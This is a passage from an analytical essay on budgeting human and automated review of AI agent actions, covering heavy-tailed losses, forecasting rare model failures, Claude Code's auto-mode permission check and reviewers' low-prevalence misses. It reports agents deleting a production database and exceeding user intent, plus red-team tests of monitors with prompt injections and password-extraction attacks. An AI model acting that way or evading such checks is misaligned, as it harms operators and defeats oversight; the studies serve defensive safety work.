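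Those counts look like a heavy tail, but the ratings are ordinal, so a 5 is worse than a 1 by an unknown amount. The ten worst incidents account for 8% of the two groups' combined harm if a 5 is ten times as harmful as a 1, and 99% if it is 10,000 times as harmful.

A rating of 1 may not even mean a small loss. One incident that harmed airplane passengers and crew has a 1 for malicious content, so the tracker seems to give a 1 even where there was little or no harm of that kind. The ratings also depend on who assigns them. The AI Incident Database supplies the tracker's reports, and its curators often rated the same incident differently because they had incomplete information, according to earlier work cited in *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025).

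Giudici and colleagues rank the ten kinds of harm by how unevenly the incidents fall across the ratings, and suggest that the top ones may deserve a closer look. Environmental harm comes first, with an index of 0.461, because nearly all the incidents have the same low rating for it. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Environmental harm also has the lowest direct severity score of the ten. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't mean greater severity, and an organisation that assigned reviewers by this ranking would start with a kind of harm that rarely appears in the tracker.

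In the insurers' report, Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. They base this on an index of incidents, which doubled each year, and an index of use, which grew about 4.5-fold each year. The number of incidents therefore roughly quadrupled even as the rate fell. They think part of the fall in the rate came from users learning where AI works reliably. An operator that gives its agents unfamiliar tasks can't count on that part of the fall.

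Their evidence that the largest losses are growing consists mainly of cases. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Some growth would happen even if severity stayed the same, because more incidents mean more chances of a very large one. At an α of 1.1, four times as many incidents would make the largest about 3.5 times as large. The losses in the two cases differ by far more than that, but the cases are hand-picked, and the larger loss is so far only a claim in a lawsuit.

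None of these sources gives an operator a value of α for its agents. Severity varies between models with similar error rates, and a few incidents are much worse than the rest, but the bank records are still the better guide to losses in dollars.

### Do small errors warn of large ones?

Fixing a fault that causes many of the fleet's $20 errors would be more valuable if it also prevented some of the expensive ones. Safety managers have argued about a similar question since the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company employee, studied tens of thousands of workplace accidents. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many managers took this "safety triangle" to mean that preventing minor accidents would prevent serious ones.

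Critics object that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original data are no longer available. One of them, Fred Manuele, also argued that fatal accidents often happen without minor ones first. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested part of the theory on more than 25,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines with more low-severity incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. More severe incidents raised that probability more, although this pattern depended on how Yorio and Moore sorted injuries by severity.

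A badly run mine probably has more accidents of every size, which would be enough to produce this result. An inspector could use the result to choose which mines to visit, but it doesn't show that preventing sprained ankles saves lives.

The effect seems limited, judging by national figures. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that the US rate of nonfatal injuries fell by 51% over 15 years, while the rate of deaths fell by only 25.5%. The article also describes a study of seven multinational companies, in which researchers judged that 21% of reported cases were serious or could realistically have been.

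Cases that were or could have been serious had different causes from the rest. The researchers compared 55 of them with 35 that could not have been serious. Breakdowns in life-saving policies and programs accounted for 42% of the first group and none of the second. The samples are small, and the study deliberately left out explosions and fires that killed several people, the accidents that matter most when harms are heavy-tailed.

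ASSP recommends recording whether each reported injury could have been serious. The fleet's operator could do the same by estimating what each $20 mistake would have cost on the largest payment the agent could make. A misread account number would count as a warning, but a clumsy sentence in a case note would not. If one routine error in a thousand were a warning, the operator would have about ten warnings a month to study besides the single consequential error.

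Wang's data suggest that mild and severe errors by language models also differ in kind. Three people classified the errors in a sample of 519 answers. None of the mildest errors were fabrications, compared with 39% of the severe ones. Most of the mild errors were failures to recall a fact correctly.

Wang also tested whether a model's errors on easy questions predict its severe errors on hard ones. Wang fitted b on the two easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels and used it to forecast how many answers on the two hardest would score 3 or more. The rank correlation between the forecasts and the actual counts was 0.44, where 1 would mean the forecasts ranked the models correctly and 0 would mean no relationship. This was below the pass mark of 0.75 that Wang had set in advance. The forecasts were too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four.

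The slopes were similar, with b averaging 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones. The main problem was that hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and the easy questions didn't show how many more. An operator who estimates the tail from simple tasks and then gives its agents difficult ones could likewise have about the right α and still expect far too few large losses.

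### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test can provide more information if it measures how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such measurements in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

Their method relies on the fact that a language model's answers vary from run to run. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. For each test prompt, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. They then convert p into a score:

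score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the riskiest prompt's score in a much larger set.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 prompts the line passes through a one-in-a-million chance of failure for the riskiest prompt in 100, and a one-in-10,000 chance for the riskiest in 1,000. It then gives:

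| Riskiest prompt in | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures, but the forecast for a million prompts includes a prompt that produces a failure about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, whereas forecasts from a lognormal curve fitted to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

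In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues studied the instructions that developers write to adapt a model to a product. They forecast how likely Claude would be to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under the worst of these instructions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the lognormal curve. The researchers caution that a model might behave differently when it isn't choosing between two written options.

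Small probabilities also add up. If each of 500,000 prompts had a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 99%.

The fleet's operator could adapt the method by replaying each test payment 100 times in a sandbox, a copy of the system where actions have no real effects, and counting how often the agent pays the wrong account. This might show that the risk is concentrated in a few actions. If ten of the month's 1,000 consequential actions each had a 10% chance of error and the rest had none, the average error rate would still be 0.1%, but reviewing those ten would catch as many errors as reviewing all 1,000. The method forecasts how likely an error is, but not how much it would cost.

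### When the test misses a rare kind of input

Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and they checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by how likely the model's reply was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the worst of 2,050 prompts scored about 60 times higher than the forecast made from 250 others.

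They trace the forecast's error to several sources. Noise in the few highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. A bend in the tail can push it either way. If the test is missing a rare and dangerous kind of input, the forecast will be too low.

Their "password game" shows how a missing kind of input does this. A model must keep a password secret while users try to extract it. Most of the prompts use ordinary tricks, but 0.32% contain text that a search algorithm has optimised to defeat the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, the line is fitted to the scores of ordinary tricks, which may carry little information about the optimised attacks, and fitting a more sophisticated curve to the same scores wouldn't fix this.

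Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method prevents this by using a score in training only when that would lower the score.

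This version cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training. Training the model only to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated grid world where an agent must avoid traps, the method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher reward did about as well. Because these errors are squared, the typical error fell by a factor of about 8 for the passwords and about 4 in the grid world.

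The gains on real prompts were smaller. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the new test sets contained only the kinds of input that appeared in training. The method can make a known rare danger easier to forecast, but there is no evidence that it works for an attack nobody has thought of. It also requires access to the model's parameters, which an operator that rents a closed model usually doesn't have.

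### What a test without failures proves

An operator that doesn't want to rely on a fitted line can still learn something from a test in which nothing goes wrong. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After n trials without a failure, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time.

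| Trials without a failure | Error rate could still be as high as | Consequential errors in the fleet at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a month |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 a month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a month |
| 132,000 | 1 in 44,000 | 1 every 44 months |

A thousand trials without an error are weak evidence that agents are safe, because the fleet's agents, whose true error rate is 0.1%, would pass such a test 37% of the time. The result would also be consistent with three consequential errors a month, which would cost an average of $330,000.

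The bound doesn't depend on the shape of any tail, and it allows for rare kinds of input that the test missed. But it requires the trials to be independent random draws from the agent's real work. Ten scenarios repeated 100 times each may provide little more information than ten trials, and ten trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 26%.

The last row of the table gives the error rate at which a $2 review of a consequential action stops being worth its cost, assuming a mean loss of $110,000. To justify dropping that review based only on the agents' record, the operator would need 132,000 consequential actions without an error, which would take the fleet 11 years. If the operator changed models every four months, each model would take only 4,000 such actions, and even from a perfect record the operator could conclude only that the error rate was below about 1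 in 1,300. The operator could reach 132,000 actions much faster with simulations, but they would have to include the rare kinds of action in the same proportions as the real work.

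## How much human and automated review catches

Most actions by AI agents seem to involve a person. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A tool call is one use of other software, so the sample includes reading as well as actions that change something. The paper reports that 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

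Claude made these classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. It also counts any kind of involvement, even if no one read the action before it happened.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that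 they are still watching. Watching works for slow mistakes but is unlikely to stop one as fast as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

The averages don't show whether anyone saw the irreversible calls. At least 27% of all calls had no human involved, so the 0.8% that were irreversible could all be among them. If 0.8% of the example fleet's actions were irreversible, reviewing all 8,000 of them at $2 each would cost only $16,000 a month. Many would be harmless, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

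The sample comes from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions on every plan start in "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The fleet's reviewers are assumed to catch 80% of errors. People approving a coding agent's commands caught a far smaller share in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

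The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. If the vendor didn't choose the timing at random, part of the decline could reflect which testers were still working after 50 prompts.

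The testers added very little to auto mode. A system in which either could block a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only six more than auto mode alone. The testers stopped 5% of the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). Some of the commands seem to have been hard for both people and software to recognise.

The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. If they could have overruled auto mode and had made the same decisions, the two together would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. A warning from auto mode would probably have made the testers more careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

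Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made that product the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own data at risk. An engineer might read a command more closely if it would delete the company's only database. But the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, and a payment to a plausible but wrong account would be harder for people to spot, and probably for software too.

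### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably harmless, and even a perfect reviewer of the fleet's consequential actions would approve 99.9% of them. It is more telling that about 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

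The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect preferences about how to write the software rather than concerns about danger. But the rate suggests that users read plans more carefully than they read repeated requests to run commands. Plans are also easy to change because they come before any work has been done.

This is a reason to set aside some of the reviewers' time for work before the agent starts. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call this work "steering", which includes setting the agent's task, constraints and permissions. Based on their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Reviewing a plan helps people know what the system can do, but it can't catch a step that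 isn't in the plan, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from real work in May and June 2026. It had a model grade harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested reached 7 or higher in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

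This is better evidence about real work than the experiment, but weaker evidence about the cause, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier projects. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary work.

### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower stage reasons about it before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the decision.

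When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and usually finds another way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms are therefore much less disruptive than they would be if each one went to a person.

In its first published tests, the company ran the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

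| | Harmless actions blocked | Real harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could have been from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

Those figures are out of date because Anthropic has since changed the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic made improvements, the share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks in the second test were new to Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from learning the old ones.

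In a separate test, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If each scenario counts as one trial, the success rate on new scenarios could still be as high as about 4% by the 3/n rule. The test is also weak evidence of how much the check helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

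The check's performance depends heavily on the actions it judges. An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues in April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that it missed 81% of the harmful actions that arose from deliberately ambiguous requests. They call this workload fundamentally different from Anthropic's. An operator whose staff give agents vague instructions can't assume a detection rate of 89%.

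More thorough checks can do better. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built one that runs each command in a sandbox, records what changed, and then asks a separate model whether the user's request covers those changes. The same command can delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, so its effects tell the approving model more than its text. On 682 coding tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this check, compared with between 14.8% and 21.2% under six existing systems. (These are shares of tasks, not miss rates, because an agent does not attempt something harmful in every task.)

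In a second set of tasks, the new check wrongly blocked only 1% of the harmless ones. But it can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. It can rehearse and reverse a deletion, but not a bank transfer or a sent email, which are among the actions an operator would most like to rehearse.

### Why people miss rare errors

The testers may have been subject to the low-prevalence effect, which psychologists have studied for two decades. People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that in the first experiments on the effect, by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

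People miss very rare targets even more often. In a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

The fleet's consequential actions have an error rate of 0.1%, which puts them with the second group, while its routine actions, at 1%, are close to the first. If reviewers checked a mixed queue and performed like the players, they would find about 92% of the $20 errors and 27% of the expensive ones. Their overall detection rate would still be about 92%, because nearly all of the errors are routine. The real rates would differ because reviewing payments is not the same task as screening pictures of luggage, but the example shows how a high overall detection rate can hide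 a low one for expensive errors.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one. This shift was large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, though, and may have inflated the average. People's ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. Professional screeners and radiologists were affected about as much as novices, so hiring experts may not solve the problem.

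Another recent explanation is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Shorter shifts might help if a reviewer's attention drifts, but they would do less if, as in the other explanation, the reviewer looks at the error and decides that it is probably fine.

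Adding reviewers can increase the number of misses if the majority decides. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and groups of seven voting by majority missed slightly more. If each person is more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it, the majority usually is too.

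If three testers each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and miss them independently, a majority vote among them would catch only about 5%. Letting any one of them block a command would raise this to about 36%. Under that rule, it would take about 15 testers to match the automated check, and they would cost 15 times as much as one and raise many more false alarms.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

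One way to make rare errors seem less rare is to add fake ones. Airports in many countries already use software that sometimes adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. This is mainly for training and monitoring, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

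Participants looked for a letter T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets that people found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. In another, where all the planted targets were of one type, participants found more real targets of that type but no more of the other. An operator who planted only wrong account numbers would therefore have little reason to expect reviewers to catch more dangerous deletions.

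Feedback can make people miss more or fewer rare targets, depending on where it is given. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made the low-prevalence effect stronger, probably because hundreds of messages confirming that nothing was there taught them how rare the targets were. Feedback on planted targets teaches them that targets are more common. Epping and colleagues used this in a field experiment on a medical labelling platform. They kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20%, but raised it from 20% to 50% in the test images that came with feedback. Labellers then missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work.

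Planting errors has not been shown to help in every setting. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen the same images. The gain can also come with more false alarms, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes about an earlier experiment in which only one of seven remedies helped, a burst of frequent targets with feedback. Kunar and colleagues falsely told people that they were missing about 40% of cancers, which similarly cut misses but raised false alarms.

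The fleet's operator could still try adding 50 fake errors a month to the 1,000 consequential actions. This would raise the share of errors in the queue from 0.1% to about 5%, and reviewing the fake errors would cost $100 a month. If detection improved by 7.6 percentage points, as it did in the letter search, the reviewers would prevent another $8,400 in expected losses a month.

Even if the reviewers didn't improve, the operator would learn their detection rate, which it can't get from bank records or case reports. It would plant 600 fake errors in a year, enough to estimate a rate of 80% to within about 3 percentage points. Planting the same kinds of error in large and small payments would also show whether the reviewers missed more of the errors in large payments. The operator could test an automated check in the same way.

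### What these rates do to the largest losses

If a check with detection rate d is equally likely to miss large and small errors, it multiplies the loss exceeded once in a given period by (1 − d)^(1/α), as derived earlier. The next table applies the measured detection rates to the fleet, with α = 1.1.

| Check | Detection rate | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $51 million | None |
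| Testers after 50 prompts | 5% | $49 million | 5% |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | $45 million | 12% |
| Automated check, ambiguous requests | 19% | $42 million | 17% |
| Fleet's assumed reviewers | 80% | $12 million | 77% |
| Automated check, 52 early cases | 83% | $10 million | 80% |
| Automated check, testers' commands | 89% | $6.9 million | 87% |

At the testers' rate, reviewing a consequential action is worth about $15 instead of $88, so a $2 review would still pay for itself. But it would do almost nothing about the rare losses that could ruin the operator. The 80% assumption could hold for a careful reviewer with few cases and enough time, but it poorly describes somebody clicking through prompts.

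The bottom row depends on the automated check stopping large errors as often as small ones. Suppose it stopped 89% of errors below $1 million but only 13.6% of larger ones. Fewer than 1% of the fleet's consequential errors are that large, so the overall detection rate would still be 88.5%. A test on 1,053 typical errors would include only about seven of the large ones, so nobody would notice the difference. Yet the loss exceeded once in 1,000 years would be $45 million, the same as with the testers.

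No one has directly measured whether this happens. The comparison of flagged sessions is somewhat reassuring because serious harm was less common in auto mode at every severity level. Anthropic's list of successes includes stopping an agent that tried to end processes across about 2,000 software containers, which would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. But the list includes only disasters that the product prevented, so it doesn't show which ones it would miss.

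### Do cheap checks make the budget question obsolete?

If software can check every action for almost nothing, and catches more than people do, an operator might not need to decide which actions to review. Anthropic no longer charges users on its individual and team plans for the check. The best argument for checking everything is that dangerous actions often look routine, as they did at Knight Capital and PocketOS, so an operator who picks which ones to review could miss them.

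The arithmetic supports doing this in the example fleet. Suppose a check costs one cent per action and raises false alarms on 0.4% of them, each of which takes a person $2 to resolve. Checking a million actions would cost about $18,000 a month. At a detection rate of 89%, it would prevent $97,900 in expected losses from consequential errors alone. (It might not catch many of the $20 errors, since auto mode looks for destructive or irreversible actions rather than misfiled notes.)

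But the operator still has to decide how strict the check should be. By Anthropic's early figures, the stricter setting, which relies on the fast filter alone, would catch another 10% or so of consequential errors, worth about $11,400 a month. Applied to all million actions, it would also raise about 81,000 more false alarms, which would cost $162,000 if people had to resolve them. Applied only to the 1,000 consequential actions, it would raise 81 more, for $162. The stricter setting is therefore worth the money only on a small share of the fleet's actions, so the operator again has to sort actions by what they could cost.

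An automated check that misses 11% of errors leaves about 1.3 consequential errors a year. Having a person review an action the check has allowed costs $2 and is worth $12.10 times the reviewer's detection rate. If a careful reviewer caught 80% of the remaining errors, each review would be worth $9.68. At the testers' overall detection rate, it would be worth $1.65, and at the 5% rate they managed on commands that auto mode had missed, about $0.63. Below a detection rate of about 17%, the operator would do better to drop the human review and spend the money elsewhere.

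All of these figures depend on the share of errors the check misses. If it missed 81%, as it did with ambiguous requests, even a reviewer like the testers would be worth about $12 per action. Operators should therefore spend part of the budget measuring what the check misses on their own work.

Sending people only the actions that the check has flagged should greatly weaken the low-prevalence effect, because roughly one in six of the actions they review would be a real error, instead of one in a thousand. At Anthropic's early error rates, the check would produce about four false alarms a month and catch slightly less than one real error among the fleet's 1,000 consequential actions. However, the reviewer must not be able to approve a flagged action with a single click, given how many blocked commands the testers approved.

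The disadvantage is that people may lose the ability to judge those cases. Mitchell and colleagues revive a 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practised its operators are when they have to take over. Passi and Singh warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Neither work measures how quickly this happens to people who oversee agents, so an operator can't yet quantify the disadvantage.

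Even with the check, Anthropic's announcement recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. With an 89% detection rate, the fleet would still have a loss above $6.9 million once in 1,000 years on average. A $1 million permission limit would remove most of that loss.

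## Rules for dividing a limited review budget

In most of the calculations so far, the fleet's operator has spent either $2 or nothing on reviewing an action. It could also vary the amount, by giving a reviewer extra time on some actions or adding a second check. The right amount depends on how many errors each extra dollar would still catch.

### How much to spend on one action

Suppose spending b dollars on reviewing an action catches a share 1 − e^(−kb) of errors, where k measures how efficient the checking is. If a $2 review catches 80% of errors, k is 0.805. A second $2 review would catch 80% of the errors the first missed, for a total of 96%, and a third would raise the total to 99.2%.

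For an action with error probability p and expected severity S, this checking prevents an expected loss of p × S × (1 − e^(−kb)). One more dollar saves about

k × p × S × e^(−kb)

which shrinks as b grows. The operator should keep spending until this saving falls to λ, the least it will accept from the last dollar. Setting the expression equal to λ and solving for b gives

b = (1/k) × ln(k × p × S / λ)

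If the result is negative, even the first dollar saves less than λ, and the best amount is zero. With λ at 1, the operator stops when another dollar of checking would save exactly a dollar. For the example fleet:

- Routine action: k × p × S is 0.805 × 1% × $20, or 0.16. Its logarithm is negative, so the operator spends nothing.
- Consequential action: k × p × S is 0.805 × 0.1% × $110,000, or 88.6, so the operator spends ln(88.6)/0.805, or $5.57.

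Spending $5.57 on each of the 1,000 consequential actions would catch 98.9% of their errors. Checking costs and expected losses from the remaining errors would total about $6,800 a month, compared with $24,000 if each action got a single $2 review.

An operator with a smaller budget has to set λ higher. With only $2,000 a month, each consequential action gets $2 and the last dollar spent saves $17.70, which is a good reason to increase the budget. Ordinary routine actions would get nothing unless the operator accepted a saving of less than 16 cents per dollar spent. But the invoice mentioned earlier, with a missing number and a 20% chance of an error, would get $1.45 at a λ of 1.

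The value of a reviewer's time can also change during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies AI systems that can pass questions to human experts who have a queue. The best policy sends a question to an expert when the expected loss from an AI error exceeds the expert's fee plus the future losses from lengthening the queue, so the threshold depends on the backlog. In that model every error does the same harm, so the fleet's operator would have to substitute each action's severity.

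### Why a rough estimate of severity is enough

Because spending depends on the logarithm of severity, a tenfold error in the severity estimate changes spending by only ln(10)/0.805, or $2.86. Capping losses at $1 million lowers the mean to $46,900 and reduces spending from $5.57 to $4.51. Using the highest capped mean calculated earlier, $226,200, raises spending to $6.47. If the mean is infinite, the calculated spending is too, so the operator has to assume some ceiling on losses, but a rough estimate of it is enough.

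Underestimating severity costs more than overestimating it. If the operator thought the mean was $11,000 instead of $110,000, it would spend $2.71 per action, and its total costs would be about $8,300 a month above the minimum. If it thought the mean was $1.1 million, it would spend $8.43 per action, and its total costs would be only about $1,700 a month above the minimum.

This tolerance helps with actions that have no dollar amount attached, such as deletions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its severity assumptions against 31 public events, including Knight Capital's loss. It suggests that coding-agent failures plausibly cost companies tens of thousands of dollars in recovery and outages. The paper presents these figures as tentative, and they don't come from insurance claims on AI agents, but the logarithmic rule doesn't need much more precision. The paper calculates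 the cost of a review as the time it takes multiplied by the reviewer's labour cost and an overhead allowance.

The rule is much more sensitive to k. At the professional testers' 13.6% detection rate, a $2 review has a k of only 0.073, and the operator would have to spend about $28.50 per consequential action to follow the rule. That would pay for about 14 testers, each of whom is likely to miss the error. The operator would do better to look for a more effective check first.

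### Checks that miss the same errors

The formula assumes that each additional dollar spent on review catches the same share of whatever earlier spending missed. That assumption fails when repeated checks have the same blind spots, as the three people who handled the Revlon payment did.

Automated checks have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same questions, but they shared so many errors that they were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Both papers tested judgements of text rather than of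 agents' actions, but an operator who uses several AI checks should expect some of their errors to overlap.

Suppose that 5% of the fleet's consequential errors would escape any number of checks. The best spending per action falls by only about six cents, but the expected remaining loss rises from about $1,240 to $6,700 a month, and the loss exceeded once in 1,000 years rises from about $870,000 to $4 million. More of the same checking would barely lower either figure.

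A different kind of check, such as comparing each payment with the amount due, might catch errors that the existing checks miss. Before adding a check, the operator can plant errors and count how many the new check finds among those the existing checks missed.

### Actions in the wrong class

The rule spends nothing on routine actions, so it offers no protection when a consequential action is misclassified as routine. Each unchecked consequential action has an expected loss of $110. If eleven of the 999,000 actions classed as routine were consequential, they would double the expected loss left after the operator had spent $5.57 on each known consequential action. A hundred would add $11,000 a month in expected losses.

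The operator needs to review a small sample of routine actions every month. The reviewer's main task is to work out what harm each action could have done with the permissions the agent had, even if it went well.

A purely random sample is poor at finding rare classification mistakes. Suppose that the actions classified as routine fall into 300 types, each a combination of tool, credentials and target, and that one type with 100 actions a month is actually consequential. A random sample of 600 actions has only about a 6% chance of including any of those 100. Reviewing two actions from every type costs the same $1,200 and is certain to include the misclassified type. Once the operator finds the mistake, it can reclassify the whole type.

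Some of the sample should still be random, because the list of types may also be wrong. The agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file, which a list based on the credentials staff had assigned to it would have missed. Even if a random sample of 600 routine actions contains no misclassified ones, the 3/n rule shows only that fewer than about 0.5% of routine actions are misclassified, which could still be 5,000 a month.

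### Approval limits

Many organisations already require approval for payments above a set amount, and another signature for still larger ones. The logarithmic rule supports this practice. If each $2 check catches 80% of the remaining errors, every fivefold rise in severity justifies one more check. For actions with an error rate of 0.1%, this gives:

| Average loss if the action goes wrong | Number of $2 checks |
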